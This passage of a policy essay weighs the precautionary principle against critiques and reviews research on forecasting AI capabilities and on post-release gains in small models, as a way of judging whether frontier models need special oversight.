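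The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and under ignorance, they don't know all the outcomes. An unprecedented model involves some of each. Evaluators can list attacks on software as a possible outcome, but there may be other outcomes nobody has thought of.

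The precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", is the best-known guide to such cases. Its versions vary widely in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

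Much of the principle's appeal comes from past cases such as asbestos. By the time scientists had proved its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Another reason for caution is that some decisions can't be reversed. This applies well to open-weight models, because a developer can delay a release by a month but can't recall a model after releasing it.

Most people also dislike a small chance of a huge loss more than the average loss would suggest. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of choosing between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people prefer to lose the $20, just as they buy insurance. The rule for testing leaves out this preference, so a society that wants insurance against disaster should test somewhat more than the rule implies.

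*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoiding risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, the case for special oversight should rest mainly on how bad the worst outcomes are, but the argument from novelty relies heavily on the fact that nobody knows how likely they are.

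### Precaution against precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle would rule out both.

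His examples show that regulation can do harm in two ways. It can delay benefits, as when long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but some patients die waiting for good ones. It can also replace one danger with another, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal, or when strict limits on arsenic make water so expensive that people dig private wells that contain even more arsenic. AI regulation could do both. Limits on release can keep security tools from honest defenders, and strict rules for frontier models could push users towards open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

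Regulation may even cause deaths by costing money, since poorer people tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites two estimates: one death per $7.25 million of spending, and one per $15 million. At those rates, spending $2 billion on testing a thousand small models would cause about 130 to 280 deaths. The estimates are old, and Sunstein notes that the effect is disputed and endorses neither figure. But the possibility of such deaths means that testing everything isn't automatically the cautious choice.

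Sunstein argues that people find the strong version persuasive because they feel losses more than missed gains, pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. He adds that unfamiliar risks worry people more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. This bias could distort the whole debate about novelty, although that doesn't show that any particular unfamiliar risk is small.

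Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Rio's. For those, he suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might support only further research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. For frontier models, this would justify testing and notification on much weaker evidence than licences would need. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) recommends weighing costs against benefits instead of applying the strong principle, and the rule for testing is a crude way of doing so.

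### Can the principle be repaired?

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this criticism the "dilemma objection": weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, and strong ones contradict themselves. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he rejects several popular replies. One is to apply the principle only to threats that pass a minimum standard of evidence, which doesn't help when the precaution's side effects pass the same standard. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as a precaution against infection. Steel sees no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria that the practice may breed. A third reply is that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. But regulating is also an action, so that duty counts against harmful regulations too.

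Steel's own answer is proportionality, meaning that the precaution should fit the risk. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he divides this into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly precaution.

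A short test of a frontier model should usually meet both requirements, because it's hard to describe a plausible catastrophe that a few weeks of testing would cause. A long ban is harder to justify consistently. If losing a tool for defending hospitals and power grids could also be catastrophic, the worry about catastrophe that supports the ban is also a reason against it.

Other defenders have looked for an exact decision rule. The most common candidate is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with this rule. Suppose one option gives 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, and another gives 15 in good circumstances and 5 in bad ones. Maximin picks the first, even if bad circumstances are very unlikely.

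Maximin is also a poor basis for rules that cover only the frontier. It ignores probabilities, so it treats a small model and a frontier model alike if both could conceivably cause the same catastrophe. The equal-uncertainty objection is strongest here. A defender of frontier-only rules has to claim that the frontier model is more likely to cause a catastrophe, which requires at least a rough idea of probability.

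The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

The last condition reintroduces some judgement of likelihood. The second is hard for a ban on frontier models to meet, because many people care a great deal about what those models could do for medicine or science. A test meets it much more easily, because it usually leaves most of those gains available afterwards. Steel objects that when the conditions hold, the decision is so easy that many rival rules would give the same answer, so Gardiner's version offers little help with hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his version captures people's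 intuitions about the central cases.

Under a rival rule, minimax regret, one chooses the option that could fall least short of the best alternative. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. The lake's death counts as −12, and a chemical treatment that may save it harms land animals, which counts as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, whether the lake will recover anyway or whether it will die regardless. The worst outcome with treatment is −17 and the worst without it is −12, so maximin rejects the treatment. But treating the lake when treatment makes no difference is only 5 worse than leaving it alone, while failing to treat a lake that could have been saved is 7 worse than treating it. Minimax regret, which also seems cautious, therefore recommends the treatment.

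*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) acknowledges the complaint that current versions of the principle are too vague to guide decisions. This vagueness also affects courts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement that proportionality can't be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis, and an EU court ruling that gives health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. But Sunstein welcomes the same Commission document's call to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

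Sunstein makes an exception for the worst cases. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which applies when nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic outcomes, and argues that it would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The principle may well be a good reason to act on AI in general, but it doesn't settle which models to cover or how strict the rules should be, and an unnecessary ban could still do a lot of damage.

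### Acting before there is evidence

Some critics of AI regulation want evidence of harm first. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours regulation, replies in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) that people can sometimes foresee a disaster that has never happened. In 1980 geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt, although it had been quiet for over a century. Before the attacks of September 2001, the FBI had information about terrorists training for attacks with aeroplanes.

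Both examples show that people don't need statistics on past disasters to take a warning seriously. But the geologists and the FBI had evidence about a particular volcano and particular people. Someone who worries about a new model merely because it is new has much less evidence. In both examples, the disaster also happened, and a fair count would include warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

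The Center for AI Policy's second argument is stronger. It responds to the critics' other point, that nobody yet knows which safety rules would work. The group argues that even if current tests were worthless, this would count only against rules that tell developers how to make models safe. Requiring analysis and reporting would still make sense, because future rules will need that evidence. The group suggests asking developers how many chips they use for training, how much they spend on cybersecurity and how they protect whistleblowers, and having them report serious incidents to outside reviewers.

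The value of information also applies to the rules themselves. Waiting for evidence makes sense if it will arrive anyway and the harm in the meantime is small or reversible, but much less sense if a few companies hold the best evidence and have no duty to share it. Reporting duties can also show that a danger is smaller than people feared, but that helps only if someone is prepared to act on the finding. A regulator should therefore say in advance which results would end a duty and which would tighten it.

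## How well a new model's capabilities can be predicted

In the toy calculation, the spread stands for how far off a forecast might be. Doubling it raises the frontier model's chance of being dangerous from 6.7% to about 23%. The argument from novelty is stronger if forecasts are worse for unprecedented models than for small ones, while about equally bad forecasts for both would strengthen the equal-uncertainty objection.

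Researchers have studied the accuracy of capability forecasts since the early 2020s, mostly using harmless tasks and models much weaker than the best available at the time.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The debate began with GPT-3, a family of models of different sizes that OpenAI released in 2020. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the loss of such models falls smoothly with scale, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. No GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly even 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Scores jumped similarly for Gopher, a DeepMind family, on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. Every Gopher model under 6 billion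 parameters scored below 30%, barely better than guessing, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. But the addition results come from very few models. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the figures don't show whether addition improved suddenly or steadily between those sizes.

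The paper also claims that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones, which is central to the dispute. People can give a large model almost any kind of input, and some abilities stay hidden until somebody tries the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic they liked. This is good evidence that a large model can have abilities its users were never meant to reach, but it doesn't measure how much harder large models are to characterise than small ones.

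*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have forecast them by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists about two dozen such abilities, with the scale at which each first appeared.

People usually read the list as evidence for the argument from novelty, but it also supports the objection. The largest entry is PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smallest is a model with 40 million parameters, trained with about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the size at which writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition. Sudden gains therefore occurred across a nearly 30,000-fold range of compute, many of them far below the frontier of the time.

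Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears can change. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models with around 70 to 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another group got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

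In 2023 three researchers at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that researchers create most of the jumps themselves by choosing harsh metrics. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all n tokens are right. Then

chance of an exact answer ≈ pⁿ

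For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting every token right in a ten-token answer rises from 11% to 60%, although the average number of wrong tokens falls by only 1.5. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The authors acknowledge that they aren't, but the results still roughly fit the predicted pattern.

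A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand exactly right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Evaluators may then conclude that the model lacks an ability it has in a weak form.

The three researchers checked their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept scoring exact answers but added many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, where two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tests used those two metrics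 anyway. In a more direct check, the researchers rescored answers from LaMDA, a family of Google models, with a metric that gives partial credit, and the jumps disappeared.

This paper shows that a sudden jump in exact answers can result from gradual improvement, which evaluators could in principle have tracked. People sometimes conclude that larger models bring no surprises, which goes too far. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, since an attacker who needs ten correct steps gets little from completing nine.

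Even when a model's loss improves steadily, its task scores can be hard to predict. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss kept improving while the scores of small models stayed near chance, but they said this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. One reason may be that small errors in the estimated success rate per step compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a fifty-step task 36% of the time. At 97% per step that falls to 22%, and at 99% it rises to 61%. A forecaster who is off by one percentage point per step could therefore be badly wrong about whether the model can do the task.

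### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists several kinds of discontinuity that persist under smoother metrics. For example, when developers train the same model many times with different random starting values, the runs can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it, even though the average over all runs rises gradually with scale. A company that trains its flagship model only once therefore can't rely on the average to predict whether that model will have the ability.

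*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical counterexample: a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric removes that limit. But even a real jump like this can be predictable, because anyone who knows how many layers the task needs can tell which models will fail. Evaluators don't have that kind of knowledge about hacking or biology.

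Small models also change suddenly as they learn. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, shift at the same moment in small models. If that result holds up, abrupt change is a general feature of how language models learn and is not unique to the frontier.

Other researchers tried to forecast the jumps. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measured performance much more finely, but for tasks with emergent behaviour it only fitted curves to known results. It made no forecasts for models of 10 billion parameters or more.

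*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) had more success. Its method condenses a model's scores on ordinary tests into a few general measures of ability, then uses them to predict performance on harder or more specific tasks. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the method often predicted where performance would jump, using only models that scored slightly above chance. It also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over several steps.

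This is strong evidence that people can predict some things about a record-breaking model. But GPT-4 was already public, so this was a test on hidden answers rather than a forecast. The method also used GPT-4's own scores on general tests, which nobody had before OpenAI trained it. It could help evaluators decide what to test first in a finished model, but it would be less useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run. Training compute, which a regulator would know in advance, predicted the four BIG-Bench tasks much less well.

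### From loss to a test score

A model's loss is much easier to forecast than its benchmark scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the reason step by step, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

A model doesn't tick a box on such a test. It gives a probability to every possible continuation of the text, and the evaluator turns those probabilities into a score:

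1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Ignore everything except the listed answers, and rescale so that their probabilities add up to 1.
4. Give one point if the correct answer has the highest probability, and zero otherwise.

The researchers then checked, question by question, how closely each quantity followed training compute. At step 1, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Step 2 did not change the rank correlations. Step 3 lowered the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and step 4 lowered it further.

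Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 scores a point if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but nothing if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. To forecast a larger model's score, a developer therefore has to forecast the probability it will give each wrong answer, and those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude. The errors in these forecasts don't simply cancel out over many questions, because each question is scored all or nothing.

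This result complicates a 2023 paper by the same lead author, which presented partial-credit metrics such as the Brier score as a way to make the jumps disappear. In 2024 he and a larger group found that the Brier score can smooth the curve but doesn't make it predictable, because the score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers.

Hooker cites the 2024 paper when she argues that forecasts of specific abilities are too poor to justify any compute threshold. The paper supports her claim for this kind of test. But although its title refers to "Frontier AI Models", the largest model it studies has 13 billion parameters. The model trained with the most compute, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, used about 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, a thousandth of the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper convincingly explains why scores are hard to forecast for models of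 that size. The mechanism it describes doesn't depend on size, so it probably affects frontier models too, but that is no reason to think it affects them more.

### What the 2026 studies add

More recent work has produced better forecasts, mostly by no longer relying on loss alone. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer can reasonably hope for from a given amount of training compute. They gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models on six public tests. For each test, they fitted a line that 98% of models should score below at their level of compute. They used open-weight models from one period to fit the line and checked it against those released over the next three months.

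On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result for planning a budget but less good for guarding against danger, because a regulator would most want to know about the models that exceed the line. If 96% of models stay below it, 4% exceed it, which is twice as many as the forecast allows.

In competition-style mathematics, new models repeatedly did better than the old line allowed, with no more compute than earlier models had used. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so none of these surprises came from record amounts of compute. The surprises came from better training methods, which developers of small models can use too. This is some of the best evidence in the literature for the equal-uncertainty objection. But because the comparison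 was limited to overlapping compute, it doesn't show how well the line would extend to a model with more compute than all earlier ones.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that scores follow any particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* they trained a small neural network on 144 earlier training runs. The network uses the first 20% of a new run to predict scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have.

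In the study, the standard formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such formulas at the frontier, because an unprecedented model often comes with a new design or new data. But the unfamiliar models also included one with 70 million parameters, smaller than any in the original data. A small model from an unusual developer can be just as unfamiliar as a new flagship, so the formulas can fail on it too.

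In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in expert solutions to hard problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps when given the text before them. The researchers combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on tests in mathematics, science and programming. On tests they had held back, their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on ordinary loss on web text.

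This could be very useful for tracking dangerous abilities, because evaluators could measure progress long before a model succeeds. They would still need expert solutions. In this study those came from strong open-weight models, which could not supply them for a problem that no model has solved, although human experts might. A ranking can also show that one model is probably better at hacking than another without showing whether either is good enough to be dangerous. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring that, because it uses results from early in a training run to forecast actual scores at a point with 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods.

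Lourie, Cho and colleagues found a different reason why forecasts from small models fail (*Small-Scale Experiments*, October 2026). Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the model. The researchers could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

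Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. About 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. On this measure, small models are less predictable. But the measure is loss, and every model in the study is tiny. Even with careful tuning, the researchers found that small errors compound when they extend a curve to larger sizes, as any forecast for an unprecedented model must.

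Lourie and colleagues infer a model's abilities from its loss, relying on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss and training data have the same abilities. Patel and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which models with nearly identical losses had very different abilities. Both findings can be right if the models Liu and others compared had different training data. But matching losses can help predict abilities only if someone has already built a model with the same loss. When OpenAI forecasts a lower log-perplexity than it has yet reached, there is no earlier model whose abilities can be checked.

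In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained tiny two-layer models on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn to notice a repeated sequence and copy what came next. Before learning this, the models formed an internal component that attends to the previous token. The component's appearance predicted the new ability about 975 training steps ahead, roughly 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

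Howe then publicly committed to his rules before training new models, an unusually careful step for this field, and 24 of 25 blind forecasts succeeded. He also built a language designed to make his simple rule fail. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the model could never acquire the ability, so the simple rule gave a false alarm in each. A rule that combined two signs avoided these false alarms.

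The method works only for an ability that researchers have already named and whose warning sign they understand. Howe limits his claim to such cases and to small models. For copying repeated text, researchers know what to look for inside the model. They know of no comparable sign for designing a pathogen or breaking into a network, and they would have no sign to watch for if nobody had thought of the ability.

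The forecasts reached very different distances beyond their data:

| Study | What the forecast used | What it tried to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Models of 4 to 34 million parameters | Loss at 268 million parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | Runs of models up to 1 billion parameters, plus the start of the new run | Scores of models up to 12 billion parameters |
| Patel and colleagues | Some tests and some of 18 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Ranking of all 18 on other tests |
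| Zhang and colleagues | Open-weight models from one period | High scores three months later, at similar compute |
| Howe | An early sign inside a two-layer model | The step at which the same model learns to copy |

None of these tests involved forecasting a new frontier model before its release. The largest jump in model size was twelvefold, in a study whose biggest model had 12 billion parameters. Researchers outside the big companies can't easily do better, since they don't have the training records of frontier models.

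### When developers make the forecast

The companies do have those records, but their judgements haven't always been good. In one early case, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the main version of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, more scale was enough. PaLM, which kept the same basic design but used about eight times as much compute, beat chance.

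The developers were only suggesting possible reasons, and this is a single example that Wei and colleagues picked because it is striking. Still, the people who knew GPT-3 best saw a flat line and thought the design might have reached a limit. A company that sees a flat line on a test of hacking or biology could make the same mistake.

OpenAI took prediction more seriously with its next model, GPT-4. According to a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, the company said that a large focus of the project was building systems that scale predictably, and that knowing a model's abilities before training could improve decisions about safety. Three years later, Pachocki nevertheless said that nobody could have predicted the abilities that came with a loss below 0.8. He was looking back, and people often misremember what they expected. But he has an interest in making OpenAI look in control of its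 technology, so his admission deserves some weight.

### An average score and one dangerous ability

Much of the disagreement about predictability arises because people are trying to predict different things. A model's average score across many tests is easier to predict than its score on any one of them. Suppose a developer forecasts 50 test scores and misses each one by about 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the misses are independent, the forecast average will be off by only about 1.4 points. The developer could then forecast general ability accurately while being wrong about almost every test.

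Hu and colleagues predicted scores much more accurately on some tasks than on others. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday description, their average error was about half a point. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 5.3 points. Guessing the average score of earlier models would have missed by 7.0 points, so their elaborate method had only a small advantage there. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier paper of theirs in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

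A regulator worries about a model's strongest dangerous ability, and its average ability is a poor guide to that. Suppose there are 20 abilities that could enable severe harm, and each has a 2% chance of turning out far stronger than anyone forecast. If those surprises are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one. If all the abilities rise and fall together, the chance is only 2%, and a forecast of general ability would predict much more of the danger. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because general skills help with many tasks but special training can strengthen one ability.

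Predictability also depends on the kind of ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the stable tests were mostly about knowledge and general reasoning, while the one that kept moving was advanced mathematics. Base models were already close to the best attainable scores on knowledge tests, but far below them in mathematics, where further training made a big difference. Hacking is probably more like mathematics, because it takes many steps and a computer can check whether an attack worked, which suits reinforcement learning. Knowing facts about pathogens is more like a knowledge test. If so, forecasts should be worse for cybersecurity than for that part of biology, but nobody in these studies tested this. They used schoolwork, competition problems and general reasoning tasks, so the policy debate still lacks the evidence it needs on these abilities.

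### Surprising for its size, or surprising to everyone

These studies don't support the claim that forecasts are always worse for frontier models. Small models are more sensitive to how developers train them, and better methods keep increasing what they can do with the same compute. The equal-uncertainty objection would be strong if only the average size of the forecasting error mattered.

But when a small model does better than forecast, its capabilities usually stay within the range evaluators have already seen in stronger models, while an unprecedented model's may go beyond it. Forecasting a small model usually means filling a gap between known results. Forecasting an unprecedented one means extending a curve past its last point, where Lourie and colleagues found that errors compound.

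This is a good reason to look more closely at unprecedented models, but it concerns the kind of surprise and does not show that surprises are more frequent at the frontier. It also becomes a weaker reason once frontier models have developed a dangerous ability, as they already have in cybersecurity.

Developers could collect better evidence with little effort. Before each training run, for smaller models as well as the flagship, a developer could write down the scores it expects on its main dangerous-capability evaluations, with a range for each, and deposit the forecast with an outside body, much as Howe did with his tiny models. It would then reveal the forecasts along with the results. After a few releases, anyone could see how often the true score fell outside the range, and whether that happened more often with the flagship than with the smaller models.

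## How far smaller models can be pushed, and how soon they catch up

Even a good forecast describes a model only as it is at release. Small and old models can also improve after release, and these gains are the strongest experimental evidence for the equal-uncertainty objection.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call them "non-model gains" in *Position*, meaning improvements that don't come from a better base model. They distinguish three kinds. Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time when people use it, so that it can reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model: better prompts, tools, fine-tuning for one job, or scaffolding, which is software that splits a job into steps and passes results between copies of the model. Google DeepMind's Big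 Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to discover a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on pathogens.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can pursue inference and systems gains, and anyone can copy a good scaffold once someone publishes how to build it. Only the few who hold the assets can pursue asset gains, but developers can hardly test for those gains without the data. Goemans and colleagues conclude that tests before release will miss more and more, and that governments need other kinds of oversight alongside rules for models.

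### One small model and 160 attempts

Their most striking example is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, which performed on a par with o3-mini (high), a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. The result comes from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. Their technique works like this:

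1. The model writes 16 separate answers to a question.
2. A program draws four of those answers at random and asks the model to combine them into a better one. It does this 16 times, which gives 16 new answers.
3. The program repeats the second step on the new answers until the model has written about 160 in all.
4. The program picks one of the last 16 at random.

Nobody marks the answers along the way. An attempt that ends in the wrong answer can still help, because the model may reuse a correct step from it. The scores, in percent, were:

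| Test | Single attempt | Most common of 160 answers | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6 | – | 56.7 |
| Reasoning Gym (games) | 53.9 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning Gym (pattern recognition) | 42.3 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

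The mathematics gains are very large, though each of those tests has only 30 problems. The gains in programming and knowledge are much smaller. The smaller knowledge gain makes sense because a model can't recover a fact it never learned by trying again. This suggests that the technique would help less with facts about pathogens than with long chains of reasoning.

Hacking may be different, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. A model with a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each try has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 160 tries, if the tries are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80). An evaluator who gave it five tries would most likely see no successes.

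Venkatraman and colleagues found that the technique's final score approaches an upper bound, which is the share of questions for which at least one answer in the pool is right. So the technique mostly helps the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine answers. The trained model beat the original on four of five tests, including programming, although the training contained no programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse at the technique on four of the five.

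The comparison with o3-mini also favors the small model, which had around 160 attempts per question, while o3-mini answered without the technique. Epoch AI describes o3-mini as a smaller version of OpenAI's o3 and dates its release to January 2025, about eight months before the paper on the technique. The result is surprising for the model's size, but stronger models already existed.

Goemans and colleagues give another example, closer to the frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which they consider the better model overall, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

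### Measuring the gains in training compute

A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and a search engine helps it with facts, so their benefits are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with training compute C scores as well with an enhancement as a model with training compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

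Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and some had a gain above 20. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had used 20 times as much training compute. Asking a model to think step by step improved results on many tests by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have, and it needed no training at all. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

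These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. The researchers also took the results from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are narrow, too. A calculator may let a model match one trained with 20 times as much compute at arithmetic without making it better at anything else, whereas extra training compute helps with almost everything.

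Goemans and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, which seems a generous reading. The survey gives a gain of more than 67-fold in mathematics from carefully cleaned data alone. Its figures above 1,000-fold come from combining such data with a vote over many answers, or from a test of how well models follow instructions.

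Extra computing when a model answers can also replace training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing on each answer reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one trained with 10²⁶. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each of these answers would cost $1 to $10. That is far too much for a free chatbot, but very little for a criminal who needs one working attack. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this tradeoff.

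Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably the quickest way to improve a small model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, while using about 2.5% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate that it can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold, and add that the new model can sometimes surpass the one it learned from.

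Distillation supports both sides of the argument. A distilled model can be more capable than its training compute suggests. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so most of the capabilities it spreads have already appeared in another model.

### What someone could do with a small model

In *Small models, big threats*, the policy researcher Prateek Puri (2026) looked for harm that people could do with models of under 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware. He took the results of over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed to reach an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

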